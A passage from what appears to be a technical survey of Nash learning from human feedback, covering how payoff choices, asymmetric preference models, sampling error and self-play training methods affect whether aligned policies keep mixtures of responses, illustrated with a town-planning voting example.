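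Why matching gains and losses keep the policy inside the Smith set can be seen from a short argument, which again needs no continuity. When gains and losses match, any policy earns exactly the tie payoff against itself, so, as with the plain share, a solution guarantees exactly a tie. Now suppose a policy gives some probability to responses outside the Smith set. The opponent can answer with only the part of the policy that lies inside the set, scaled up to a full distribution. The first player's responses from inside the set then average a tie, while those from outside lose every time. The total is below a tie, so the policy isn't a solution. (If the policy has no responses inside the set, any member of the set beats it.)

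Many functions qualify. Shi and colleagues give a recipe: choose any payoffs below Ψ(1/2) for the losing shares, then set each winning payoff so that its gain equals the cost of the matching loss. The choice still affects the proportions of the mixture. For a cycle of three, the earlier formula continues to hold with each majority margin replaced by the gain from that majority. For the town with groups of 45%, 35% and 20%, this gives:

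| Payoff Ψ(t) | Park | Housing | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| log(t/(1 − t)) | 0.628 | 0.091 | 0.281 |
| (t − 1/2)³ | 0.885 | 0.004 | 0.111 |

All three policies are mixed and give only responses from the Smith set, but under the cubed payoff a resident would almost never hear about housing. The conditions rule out certain failures, but the developer still has to decide how evenly the policy mixes responses.

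### Payoffs that record only who won

Suppose the payoff is −3 for a loss, 0 for a tie and 1 for a win, whatever the size of the majority. The payoffs for a win and the matching loss add up to −2, which is less than twice the tie payoff, so the mixing inequality fails for every uneven split. Shi and colleagues prove that every solution is still mixed when no response is majority-preferred.

No pure policy can be a solution. If a policy always produces the same response, the opponent can always produce one that beats it, so the policy guarantees only −3, the lowest payoff in the game. A policy that spreads its probability equally over all n responses matches the opponent's response 1/n of the time, whatever that response is. It earns 0 when they match and at least −3 otherwise, so it guarantees at least −3 + 3/n.

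The earlier counterexample fails here because this payoff treats a loss by a single vote the same as any other loss. In the four-response game, responses in the cycle average (1 − 3 + 0)/3 = −0.67, while the fourth response gets −3 against each of them. As its share of the vote rises towards 1/2, its payoff stays at −3 and jumps to 0 only at an exact tie. The continuity assumption excludes this jump. Shi and colleagues also prove that such a payoff is Smith consistent, provided the payoff for a win is strictly higher than for a tie.

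The jump matters less in practice than in the theorem. If the payoff instead rises steeply but continuously, from −3 at a share of 49% to 0 at 50%, the theorem applies and mixing is no longer guaranteed. But in the four-response game, the policy collapses to a single response only if the fourth response has more than about 49.8% support against each of the others. A panel of 101 people who each make a strict choice can't produce a loss that narrow, because the closest possible loss is 50 votes out of 101, or 49.5%. The inequality is necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible population, but a payoff that violates it can still give mixed solutions on the data a developer has.

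#### Majority-vote labels

Developers can end up with win-or-lose payoffs without choosing them. As Halpern and colleagues note, many developers reduce each pair to a single label by majority vote before training. If the labels reflect the majority of the whole population, a preference model that fits them perfectly predicts 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. The game then has the payoff 0, 1/2, 1, which satisfies the matching condition exactly. The solution is Kreweras's version of the maximal lottery, which gives the park, housing and the market a probability of 1/3 each.

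Real labels usually come from small panels, which produce something between the plain share and a win-or-lose payoff. Suppose a fresh panel of five residents votes on each comparison. A response that 60% of the town prefers then wins the panel's vote about 68% of the time, and one that 80% prefer wins about 94% of the time. A model trained on enough of these labels learns the chance of winning the vote:

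Ψ(t) = 10t³(1 − t)² + 5t⁴(1 − t) + t⁵

This function is continuous, and it satisfies the matching condition because one of the two responses must win each vote, so their chances add up to 1. In the unequal town, it gives the park 0.55, housing 0.12 and the market 0.33, a slightly more even mixture than the 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 from the plain share. With larger panels, the curve gets steeper at 1/2 and approaches the jump, and the mixture approaches one third for each option.

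Majority-vote labels therefore don't prevent mixing or break Smith consistency in the preference game. To keep the plain share, a developer can train on individual annotators' choices instead. Munos and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this training recovers the probability that a random person prefers one response to the other.

### Learned preference models

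Shi and colleagues apply their conditions to the preference model P_θ by treating its prediction as Ψ(P(y ≻ y')). For Condorcet consistency, the prediction must be at least 1/2 when y beats y', below 1/2 when y loses to y', and exactly 1/2 when a response is compared with itself. Meeting these conditions is enough, even if the predicted percentages are otherwise badly wrong.

Smith consistency adds the requirement that the two orders of a pair add up to 1:

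P_θ(y ≻ y') + P_θ(y' ≻ y) = 1

A model with this property is called antisymmetric, because the margins for the two orders are equal and opposite. Setting y' = y shows that any response compared with itself scores 1/2. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) notes that this property also makes the two players' scores add up to 1. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) concludes from Shi and colleagues' theorem that preference models need to be antisymmetric to keep the policy inside the Smith set.

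The arguments for sufficiency apply to one pair at a time, so they hold even when the model's errors vary from pair to pair, provided that the model is antisymmetric and gets the direction of every majority right. Getting every direction right is hard. The preference model that Munos and colleagues trained to compare summaries agreed with at most about 78% of human ratings in a test set of high-confidence judgements. When the model reverses a majority, the guarantees apply to the model's majorities instead of people's.

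#### Why the order of the responses matters

True preferences are automatically antisymmetric, but a model's predictions often aren't, because the model reads one response before the other. The model of Munos and colleagues receives a text followed by "Summary 1" and "Summary 2" and outputs one number, which a sigmoid function converts into a probability. Their theory assumes antisymmetry, but this design doesn't ensure that the probabilities for the two orders sum to 1.

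PairRM, a widely used comparison model from *LLM-Blender* (2023), also reads the two candidates in sequence. The paper says the results for the two orders "might not be consistent", so PairRM's training shuffles the order to reduce the problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) that the output of such models is "still highly asymmetric" after shuffling. PairRM supplied the preferences in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), which trains towards the same equilibrium as NLHF, and *S-SPPO* (2026) still uses PairRM. Shi and colleagues point out that the preference models in *LLM-Blender*, *Self-Play Preference Optimization* and the work of Munos and colleagues don't guarantee antisymmetry.

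Larger models used as judges have the same weakness. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) collected more than 410,000 judgements from 21 language models, showing them the responses in both orders. They represent the effect of order as a constant that raises the log-odds of the response in one position and lowers those of the other. We can use this to work out what happens in the game.

Suppose a model favours whichever response comes first, so that it predicts a 60% preference for the first of two identical responses. Suppose also that the policy's response always comes before the opponent's. If 55% of people prefer y1 to y2, the model predicts 65% for y1 when y1 comes first and 55% for y2 when y2 comes first. These predictions add up to 120% instead of 100%.

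A developer who solves the game on a list of sampled responses might still enter 1/2 for each response against itself, as the definition requires. The payoffs are then:

| First player produces | Opponent produces y1 | Opponent produces y2 |
|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| y2 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The first player now scores above a tie whenever the two responses differ, whichever one it gives, so the opponent tries to match. The solution makes the opponent's two choices equally good, which requires the first player to produce y1, the majority-preferred response, only 26% of the time and y2 74%. This mixture reflects the reading order and has nothing to do with disagreement among people.

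If the developer enters the model's own 60% for self-comparisons, always producing y1 is again the only solution. But mixing is no longer guaranteed, because with a bias towards the first position, a win raises the payoff by less than the matching loss lowers it. In the town with three equal groups, a fourth option that lost 50.5–49.5 to each of the others would receive all the probability. A bias towards the second position preserves mixing but can put probability outside the Smith set. Correcting only the self-comparisons is therefore not enough, and can make the result worse.

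#### Averaging the two orders

A simple correction is to run the model in both orders and combine the results:

Q(y ≻ y') = [P_θ(y ≻ y') + 1 − P_θ(y' ≻ y)] / 2

Swapping y and y' turns Q into 1 − Q, so the values for the two orders add up to 1. When a response is compared with itself, the two predictions cancel and Q is 1/2. In the example, Q is 54.8% for y1 over y2, close to the true 55%, and the solution is again to produce y1 every time.

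Scoring each pair in both orders doubles the number of model calls, from 120 to 240 for 16 sampled responses. During training, a developer can instead make one call per comparison, choosing the order at random and using P_θ(y ≻ y') if y comes first or 1 − P_θ(y' ≻ y) if y' does. The average payoff is then Q, with some extra noise. *LLM-Blender* already used both orders when ranking candidates, subtracting one order's score from the other's.

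As Cai and colleagues show, the average is not the probability the model would give without the order effect. Under their description of the effect, averaging shrinks the margins but doesn't change which response wins each pair. If the bias is so strong that the first of two identical responses gets 88%, a true 80% majority averages to only 66%. The mixture changes less than the margins do, because they all shrink together. In the unequal town, the park gets 0.645, housing 0.086 and the market 0.269, compared with 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3.

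Averaging the log-odds for the two orders avoids the shrinkage if the order effect really is a constant shift. The log-odds of y over y' become

[log-odds of P_θ(y ≻ y') − log-odds of P_θ(y' ≻ y)] / 2

and the shift cancels exactly, which returns the full 80%. This version is also antisymmetric, so the choice between the two affects only the proportions of the mixture. If the bias varies from pair to pair, neither version recovers the true shares. Both can also inherit a bias from the annotators, which is why *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* recommends randomising the order in which people see the responses.

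A developer can instead build antisymmetry into the model. Zhang and colleagues have the model read each response separately and assign it a vector. In the simplest version, each vector has two coordinates, (a, b) for y and (a', b') for y', and the log-odds that people prefer y are

a·b' − b·a'

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, and comparing a response with itself gives log-odds of 0, a probability of 1/2. The formula can also represent a cycle. Three vectors of equal length, 120 degrees apart, give three responses that each beat the next by the same majority. If b is the same for every response, the log-odds depend only on the difference between the a values, which is the Bradley–Terry model. With enough coordinates, the method can represent any antisymmetric table of log-odds.

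This design also needs fewer readings for long lists, because it takes one per response instead of one per pair. Sixteen responses take 16 readings, compared with 240 for averaging. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on cyclic preferences, the model predicted the preferred response almost perfectly, while a Bradley–Terry reward model did no better than guessing.

Neither correction makes a model's predictions match what people think. Cai and colleagues found that AI judges can still differ systematically from humans after the order effect is removed, and used a limited number of human comparisons to adjust for the difference.

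## How the mixture changes when measured preferences change

In ordinary NLHF the payoff is the share P(y ≻ y') itself, so a small change in people's preferences changes the payoff only slightly. The equilibrium usually changes only slightly too, but at some points a tiny change in preferences replaces it with a very different policy. Because developers estimate preferences from samples, sampling error near such a point can give them a very different policy from the one people's actual preferences would produce.

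### Gradual change within a cycle

Munos and colleagues illustrate how the mixture changes gradually with an example of three types of people, each of whom cares about only one pair of responses. Type 1 prefers y2 to y1, type 2 prefers y1 to y3, and type 3 prefers y3 to y2. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and the other two types make up 1/3 + ε/2 each. The equilibrium gives y1 and y2 a probability of 1/3 + ε/2 each and y3 a probability of 1/3 − ε.

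| ε | y1 | y2 | y3 | Response with the highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.433 | y2 |
| −0.01 | 0.328 | 0.328 | 0.343 | y2 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.338 | 0.323 | y1 |
| 0.10 | 0.383 | 0.383 | 0.233 | y1 |

As ε passes zero, the equilibrium barely moves, while RLHF without a KL penalty switches from always producing y2 to always producing y1.

Munos and colleagues state the formula for ε between −1/3 and 1/3. At ε = 1/3, type 1 disappears and y1 and y2 tie. The formula then gives an even mixture of y1 and y2, but always producing y1 is also an equilibrium. The example therefore shows the mixture changing gradually only while the preferences form a cycle.

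The same is true of the town as long as its majorities form a cycle. With only the three rankings used earlier, the margin formula simplifies to give the park a probability of 1 minus twice group C's share, housing 1 minus twice group A's, and the market 1 minus twice group B's. A change of one percentage point in a group's share therefore changes the corresponding probability by two percentage points.

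### The jump at a tie

Now suppose that group A grows at the expense of group B, while group C stays at 20%:

| Groups A, B, C | Market over park | Park, housing, market |
|---|---|---|
| 45%, 35%, 20% | 55% | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 |
| 49%, 31%, 20% | 51% | 0.60, 0.02, 0.38 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 50% | any mixture from 0.60, 0, 0.40 to 1, 0, 0 |
| 51%, 29%, 20% | 49% | 1, 0, 0 |

As residents switch from group B's ranking to group A's, the market's probability rises to 0.40, then drops to zero once group A passes half of the town. A switch by two residents in a hundred can lower it from 0.38 to zero. With group C at 40%, the drop is twice as large, and the policy recommends the market about 80% of the time when group A is just under half of the town and never when it is just over half.

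Every Condorcet-consistent method has jumps like this. With two responses, it must switch from always producing one to always producing the other when support for the second rises from 49.9% to 50.1%. Brandl and colleagues contrast this with random dictatorship, which gives each of two responses a probability equal to its share of support, so the probabilities change gradually.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, with a continuous payoff, a fixed policy's worst average margin never changes by more than the largest change in any majority margin. For example, if the shares change from 49%, 31% and 20% to 51%, 29% and 20%, the old mixture still wins at least 49.2% of the time against any option. But it recommends the market to 38% of users, while the new equilibrium never recommends it. Near a tie, very different policies have almost the same guaranteed win rate, so a small change in preferences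 can change which one is best.

### Equilibria at the tie

At the tie itself, the mixtures approached from both sides are equilibria. A mixture is an equilibrium if its average margin over every response is zero or more. The equilibria on each side meet this condition as the shares approach the tie, and numbers that are never negative can't have a negative limit, so the mixture they approach meets it too. From one side, that mixture is 0.60, 0, 0.40, and from the other it is the park alone. Any weighted average of two equilibria is also an equilibrium, so every mixture between these two is an equilibrium at the tie.

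Mathematicians call this property of the set upper hemicontinuity. It doesn't help a developer who has to deploy a single policy, because whatever probability the developer gives the park at the tie differs by at least 0.2 from the probability just to one side of the tie or the other.

Liu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both defend the assumption that there are no ties. They argue that an odd number of labellers rules out ties and that a more precise comparison can resolve any that occur. Brandl and Brandt add that whenever there are several equilibria, one extra voter, whatever their ranking, leaves only one. The assumption therefore ensures a definite answer, but one person's ranking can still change it. If 100 residents are exactly at the tie, a newcomer with group A's ranking makes the park certain, while one with group B's ranking produces a mixture of 0.60, 0.01 and 0.39.

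Jumps can also occur when no pair is close to a tie. In the earlier four-response example, y1, y2 and y3 form a cycle of 60% majorities, and y4 gets 40% against both y2 and y3. If y4 gets 69% against y1, the equilibrium gives y1, y2 and y3 a probability of one third each. If y4 gets 71%, the probabilities are 0.24 for y1, 0.51 for y2, 0 for y3 and 0.24 for y4. Populations with several equilibria are negligibly rare, so a real population is very unlikely to be exactly at a jump, but it can easily be near one.

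### Smoothing with a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium, as Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, note. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, prove that this equilibrium varies continuously with the measured preferences. For a general class of penalties, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, show that the equilibrium moves by at most the change in the payoffs divided by the strength of the penalty. A weak penalty therefore still allows large moves. The following table gives the town's equilibria when the reference policy treats the three options equally:

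| Penalty strength τ | Shares of 49%, 31%, 20% | Shares of 51%, 29%, 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57, 0.23, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 0.61, 0.02, 0.37 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| none | 0.60, 0.02, 0.38 | 1, 0, 0 |

At 0.1 the jump disappears, but the park gets only 60% of the probability even when it is majority-preferred, and part of the spread comes from the reference policy rather than the residents' preferences. At 0.001 the change is continuous but so steep that in practice it is still a jump.

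### Sampling error

If 55% of a population prefers one response to another, a random sample of 100 labellers shows the opposite majority about 13% of the time and a tie about 5% of the time. If a coin toss settles ties, the sample gets the direction wrong about one time in six. The chance of a wrong direction depends heavily on the size of the sample and of the majority:

| True majority | 5 labellers | 100 labellers | 1,000 labellers |
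|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 48% | 42% | 26% |
| 55% | 41% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | 32% | 2% | under 0.1% |

In the town with groups of 45%, 35% and 20%, the market beats the park by 55% to 45%. A developer who surveys 100 residents therefore has about a one in six chance of concluding that the park is majority-preferred and training a model to recommend nothing else. Even when the sample shows the cycle, the mixture's probabilities are imprecise. Any error in a group's measured share doubles in the corresponding probability, which gives each probability a standard error of about 0.1. With 1,000 residents, the standard error falls to about 0.03.

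Condorcet consistency only requires the preference model to get the direction of each majority right, but a small sample can't establish that direction when preferences are close to a tie.

The bound from Khalaf and colleagues limits how much sampling error can lower the win rate. If every estimated share is within three percentage points of the truth, the estimated equilibrium wins at least 47% of the time against any response. There is no similar bound on how much diversity can be lost.

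Another source of error is the preference model's predictions for pairs that nobody compared, and Ma and colleagues point out that these errors pass directly into the equilibrium. Their correction uses the gaps between observed and predicted choices and accounts for how likely each comparison was to be collected. Small prediction errors then have only a second-order effect.

### Robust maximal lotteries

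Even when each group's margins are accurate, the pooled result depends on how much weight each group gets. Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries, which use separate margins for each group and allow up to a fraction ρ of the total weight to move between groups. The robust lottery maximises the worst-case margin over all allowed weights and opponents, and a linear programme can find it. With ρ = 0 it is the ordinary maximal lottery, and with ρ = 1 it protects the worst-off group, however small that group is.

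They tested the method on rankings of language models. They took 37,109 LMArena votes on 23 models, cast between April and July 2025, and grouped them by prompt language. English accounted for 26,172 votes, Polish 4,842, Russian 3,530 and Chinese 2,565. They also used votes on 15 models from HUMAINE, a dataset that records voters' demographics, and grouped the voters by ethnicity. For both datasets, they computed the lotteries from 80% of the votes, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 200 resampled versions of the data.

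On LMArena, the ordinary lottery contained only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery with ρ = 1 also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On both datasets, raising ρ improved the held-out win rate for the worst-off groups and slightly lowered it for the best-off. On LMArena, the gap between the win rates on fitted and held-out votes also shrank from about 6 points to about 2, which suggests that the ordinary lottery was partly fitting noise.

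Some of the apparent disagreement between languages may also be noise. In the pair of models with the most disagreement, English-language voters favour Opus 4 and voters in the other three languages favour Gemini 2.0 Flash, but this pair had only 5 comparisons in Chinese, 10 in Russian and 17 in Polish. The method's statistical guarantee doesn't cover sampling error of this kind, because it allows for error in the group weights but treats each group's margins as known. The guarantee is also loose. For four groups and 37,109 votes, it ensures with 95% confidence that the lottery wins at least about 45% of the time against any model, and with 1,000 votes, only about 20%.

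The paper's invented example of English- and Spanish-speaking users shows a drawback that robustness can have. The ordinary lottery splits its probability almost evenly between options 1 and 3 when English speakers are just under half of users, but always picks option 1 when they are just over half. With ρ = 1, the robust lottery gives option 1 a probability of 2/3 and option 2 a probability of 1/3, whatever the sizes of the groups. It wins at least 40% of the time in each group, whereas option 1 alone wins only 20% of the time against option 3 among Spanish speakers. However, the robust lottery includes option 2 only because it beats option 3, even though both groups prefer option 1 to option 2 by 80% to 20%.

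#### From ranking models to choosing responses

The same linear programme works for responses if the alternatives are the candidate answers to one prompt. However, each pair of answers may have only three to five judgements, too few to divide by group. LMArena averages about 147 votes per pair of models only because it pools them over many prompts. For responses, the developer would need a preference model that predicts each group's choices, and the method would treat those predictions as exact.

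The choice of groups also matters more for responses than for leaderboards. A leaderboard needs one lottery for everyone, so hedging across languages makes sense. A policy can already use different mixtures for Polish and English prompts, so hedging is more useful for divisions the prompt doesn't reveal, such as the political views of someone asking about a vacant lot.

### What to report

A developer should report the number of labellers and a confidence interval for each majority that affects the mixture. If 55% of 100 labellers prefer one response to another, the 95% interval is roughly 45% to 65%, so the sample is too small to show whether there is a cycle.

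The developer should also recompute the equilibrium on several hundred resampled datasets, drawing labellers at random with replacement for each one and keeping each labeller's judgements together, since those judgements are related. The developer should then report how often the equilibrium is a single response, how often each response appears, and how widely each response's probability varies. An average alone can mislead. If five in six resamples give the park a probability of 0.6 and the rest give it 1, the average is 0.67, which no resample produced. Near a tie, these frequencies show how fragile the result is, but they aren't reliable estimates of the probability that the true equilibrium is mixed.

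If the resamples disagree, the developer can relax the guarantee slightly and choose the mixture with the highest entropy among those that win at least 49% of the time against every response. Unlike the exact equilibrium, this mixture changes continuously with the measured shares. With two responses, it gives each the same probability when the majority is 51%, and gives the preferred response 90% of the probability when the majority is 60%. However, a majority-preferred response no longer gets all the probability.

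## Training a model that keeps the mixture

Even when a prompt has a mixed equilibrium, training may not produce a model that mixes responses. In the simplest form of self-play, the model circles around the equilibrium and moves further from it with each update. Later methods correct this, mostly with a KL penalty, but the penalty also spreads probability across responses for reasons unrelated to people's disagreement.

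### Self-play on a three-way cycle

In self-play, the model's opponent is a copy of itself. The multiplicative-weights update changes each response's probability according to its win rate against the current policy π_t:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t))

Here η is the step size, and ∝ means that we rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Take the town with three equal groups, whose equilibrium gives each option a third. Suppose the model starts at 0.50 for the park and 0.25 each for housing and the market, and η is 3. Against this policy, the park wins 50% of the time, housing 45.8% and the market 54.2%. Multiplying each probability by exp(3 × win rate) and rescaling gives 0.498, 0.220 and 0.282. Further updates give:

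| Updates | Latest policy (park, housing, market) | Average of all policies so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.31, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.43, 0.20, 0.38 |
| 12 | 0.13, 0.45, 0.42 | 0.31, 0.25, 0.44 |
| 18 | 0.30, 0.58, 0.12 | 0.28, 0.35, 0.37 |
| 24 | 0.68, 0.17, 0.15 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 |

While the model recommends the park often, the market gains because it beats the park. Housing then gains on the market, and the park gains on housing. After one full loop, the model recommends the park 68% of the time, up from 50% at the start. The average of the policies recommends each option with a probability within 0.03 of one third.

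The outward drift isn't an accident of these numbers. Measure the distance from the equilibrium π* by KL(π* ‖ π_t). One update changes it by

log[Σ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t))] − η/2

Because the exponential function is convex, the first term is at least η times the policy's average win rate against itself, which is η/2. The inequality is strict unless every response has the same win rate, which happens only at the equilibrium. So every update increases the distance, and a smaller step size only slows the increase.

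The average policy does approach the equilibrium, because the updates add up. After T updates, the log of the ratio between two responses' probabilities has changed by ηT times the difference in their win rates against the average policy. That log grows much more slowly than T, so the differences in win rate shrink towards zero. The equilibrium is the only policy against which all three responses do equally well.

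### Deploying one checkpoint

Developers usually deploy the last checkpoint, but in the example, the response that checkpoint favours depends on when training stops. The model mostly recommends the market after 6 updates and the park after 24. The last policy in the table wins only 41% of the time against a policy that always recommends the market, whereas the average policy wins at least 49% of the time against any option.

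A developer could deploy the average exactly by storing all 25 checkpoints and picking one at random for each request. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, call this prohibitive for large models. Averaging the checkpoints' parameters takes less storage, but it only approximates averaging their probabilities. Munos and colleagues tried a moving average of parameters on a summarisation task. The averaged model won 48% of comparisons with the last checkpoint in one setting and 66% in another.

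This makes it important to check which policy a theorem covers. Several methods, including the one in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, have a guarantee only for the average of the policies produced during training. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) tested that method and iterative versions of DPO and IPO on a preference cycle with majorities of 90%, 90% and 80%. All three circled away from the equilibrium.

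### Updates that stop the circling

#### Playing against a mixture with the reference

Nash-MD, which Munos and colleagues introduced together with NLHF, changes the opponent. It first forms a compromise between the current policy and the reference policy, then updates against that compromise:

1. π̃_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ)
2. π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π̃_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π̃_t))

The first step pulls the policy back towards the reference, which counteracts the outward drift. The last policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty of strength τ. If the step size shrinks at the right rate, the KL distance between the policy and this equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T updates. By this bound, about 8,000 updates guarantee a distance below 0.1 when τ is 0.1, and about 800,000 do when τ is 0.01.

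Other methods use the same pull towards the reference but play against the current policy itself. Some of these also have guarantees for the last policy. Munos and colleagues point out that one such guarantee weakens as the reference policy's smallest positive probability shrinks, which is a problem for language models because they give most strings a tiny probability. The Nash-MD bound doesn't depend on that smallest probability.

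#### Looking ahead

The extragradient method of Zhou and colleagues makes a trial update, sees how each response does against the trial policy, and then makes the real update from the original starting point:

1. π_{t+½}(y) ∝ π̃_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t))
2. π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π̃_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_{t+½}))

The trial policy shows where the circling is heading, so the real update can correct for it. This requires two rounds of comparisons per update.

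We can compare the methods by applying one update of each to the last policy in the table above, again with η = 3:

| Update | Park, housing, market | KL distance from the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68, 0.17, 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Multiplicative weights | 0.69, 0.13, 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Look-ahead, no penalty | 0.67, 0.13, 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Nash-MD, τ = 0.1, even reference | 0.59, 0.18, 0.23 | 0.13 |

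Looking ahead makes the policy move slightly toward the equilibrium instead of slightly away from it, even without a penalty. Nash-MD moves the policy much further toward the equilibrium, but the comparison favors Nash-MD because the reference policy, which weights the responses equally, happens to be the equilibrium.

A cheaper relative, optimistic multiplicative weights, replaces the trial update with a guess based on the previous round:

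π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · [2P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1})])

#### Moving the reference

COMAL keeps the penalty but changes what it refers to:

1. Solve the game with a KL penalty towards the current reference policy.
2. Make the solution the new reference policy, and repeat.

No round moves the policy further from the equilibrium of the original game, whatever the value of τ. Because the reference policy also changes, the penalty stabilises training without tying the final policy to the initial model. The last policy converges even if the developer solves each round only approximately.

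*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that plain self-play may be unstable, so it places the self-play updates inside a related stabilising procedure. It proves that the last policy converges with high probability when responses share parameters, as they do in a neural network. Most other proofs assume a separate parameter for every response.

### What the guarantees assume

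| Method | Policy that converges | Target | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | average | original equilibrium | suitable step size |
| Nash-MD | last | equilibrium with penalty | shrinking step size |
| Extragradient | last | equilibrium with penalty | step size limited by the number of responses |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | last | original equilibrium | some equilibrium uses every response |
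| COMAL | last | original equilibrium | some equilibrium has the same support as the initial policy |

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that with optimistic multiplicative weights, after an initial phase, the gap between the last policy and an equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per update, even when the equilibrium isn't unique. In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) prove a similar rate for a family of optimistic methods in harmonic games, a class of multiplayer games in which incentives run in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. They don't study language models.

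The conditions in the last two rows hold when the park, housing and the market are the only options. They fail if the model can also recommend a car park that loses to all three, because every equilibrium gives the car park zero probability while the initial model gives it some. They also fail whenever one response is majority-preferred. A language model gives positive probability to every string, and earlier simulations suggest that equilibria use only a few responses, so the conditions will rarely hold for a real prompt. The methods may still work when the conditions fail, but these theorems don't guarantee it.

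The extragradient guarantee holds even without a full-support equilibrium, but only for step sizes up to 1/(τ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of responses. With τ = 0.01, reducing the bound on the KL distance a hundredfold takes about 3,200 updates for three responses and about 920,000 for 1,000. Real training uses much larger steps and noisy estimates of the win rates. With noise, Zhou and colleagues prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, whose size depends on the noise level. Horwitz and colleagues extend the extragradient result to games whose payoffs also depend on how much the outcomes vary.

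With a weak enough penalty, the extragradient method can also approximate the equilibrium of the original game. The duality gap measures how close the approximation is. It is the highest win rate any opponent achieves against the policy minus the lowest win rate the policy achieves against any opponent. The number of updates needed to reach a gap of ε grows roughly as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for the average policy under multiplicative weights.

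But a small gap doesn't guarantee a mixture. In the town with groups of 45%, 35% and 20%, a policy that always recommends the park loses 55% to 45% at worst, so its gap is only 0.1. The equilibrium recommends the park with probability 0.6, but a developer who accepts any policy with a gap of 0.1 could end up with one that recommends only the park.

### Diversity that comes from the penalty

The equilibrium with a KL penalty satisfies

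π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ)

This is the RLHF solution with the reward replaced by the response's win rate against the policy itself. Because π appears on both sides of the equation, a developer has to find it by iteration. Horwitz and colleagues note that Nash-MD and the extragradient method are both meant to find this policy.

The formula can spread probability across responses even when the original equilibrium puts it all on one. Suppose 51% of people prefer the first of two responses and the reference policy gives them equal probability. Against any policy, the first response's win rate is exactly 0.01 higher than the second's, so the ratio of their probabilities is exp(0.01/τ). With τ = 0.01, the first response gets about 73% of the probability, and with τ = 0.001 it gets more than 99.99%.

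In RLHF, the same majority gave a 98–2 split at τ = 0.01. The results differ because the two methods use different scales. For a narrow majority, the gap in Bradley–Terry rewards is about four times the gap in win rates, so NLHF at a given τ spreads probability about as much as RLHF does at 4τ. Someone who compares them at the same τ might credit the game with diversity that comes from an effectively stronger penalty.

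A cycle behaves differently. Suppose the town has three equal groups and the reference policy recommends the park 90% of the time and the other two options 5% each. RLHF returns that reference policy at any τ. The next table compares the Nash solution for this cycle with the solution for the 51–49 majority:

| Penalty strength τ | 51–49 majority, even reference | Three-way cycle, reference 90% park (park, housing, market) |
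|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52%, 48% | 0.77, 0.02, 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 73%, 27% | 0.34, 0.27, 0.39 |
| 0.001 | over 99.99%, under 0.01% | 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 |

As the penalty weakens, the spread in the first case disappears, while the mixture in the second approaches the equilibrium. With a strong penalty and a lopsided reference policy, the model mixes less than the equilibrium for people's preferences. A developer can find out where a model's diversity comes from by training with several values of τ or with different reference policies. If the spread shrinks as τ falls, or follows the reference policy, it comes at least partly from the penalty.

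However, weak penalties make training harder. The Nash-MD bound grows as 1/τ², and experimental results are consistent with this. In the *COMAL* experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, INPO, a method that trains towards the penalised equilibrium, worked best with τ at about 0.0007, but its performance fell sharply after six rounds of training. It needed a τ of about 0.03 to stay stable for 18 rounds. At that strength, the equilibrium for a 51–49 majority is about 57–43, so the penalty itself considerably spreads probability across the responses.

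### What the training experiments measured

#### The colour experiments

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero and colleagues, 2025) measured the mixture directly. As described earlier, a small model trained on cyclic preferences over three colours gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one. Several details of the training affect how much we can conclude from this result.

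The method samples several answers from the model and rewards each by its average preference over the others. The preferences come from a table of shares in the synthetic data, so errors from a preference model didn't affect training. Training used no KL penalty, which rules out one artificial source of spread in the answers. But the researchers raised the entropy bonus to encourage exploration and made 10% of each batch a uniform sample of the three colours. The listed settings for the RLHF run include neither, and that run lasted 4 epochs instead of 30. The published algorithm also returns the uniform mixture of all the policies from training. The guarantee applies to that average, and returning it doesn't test whether a single checkpoint would keep the mixture.

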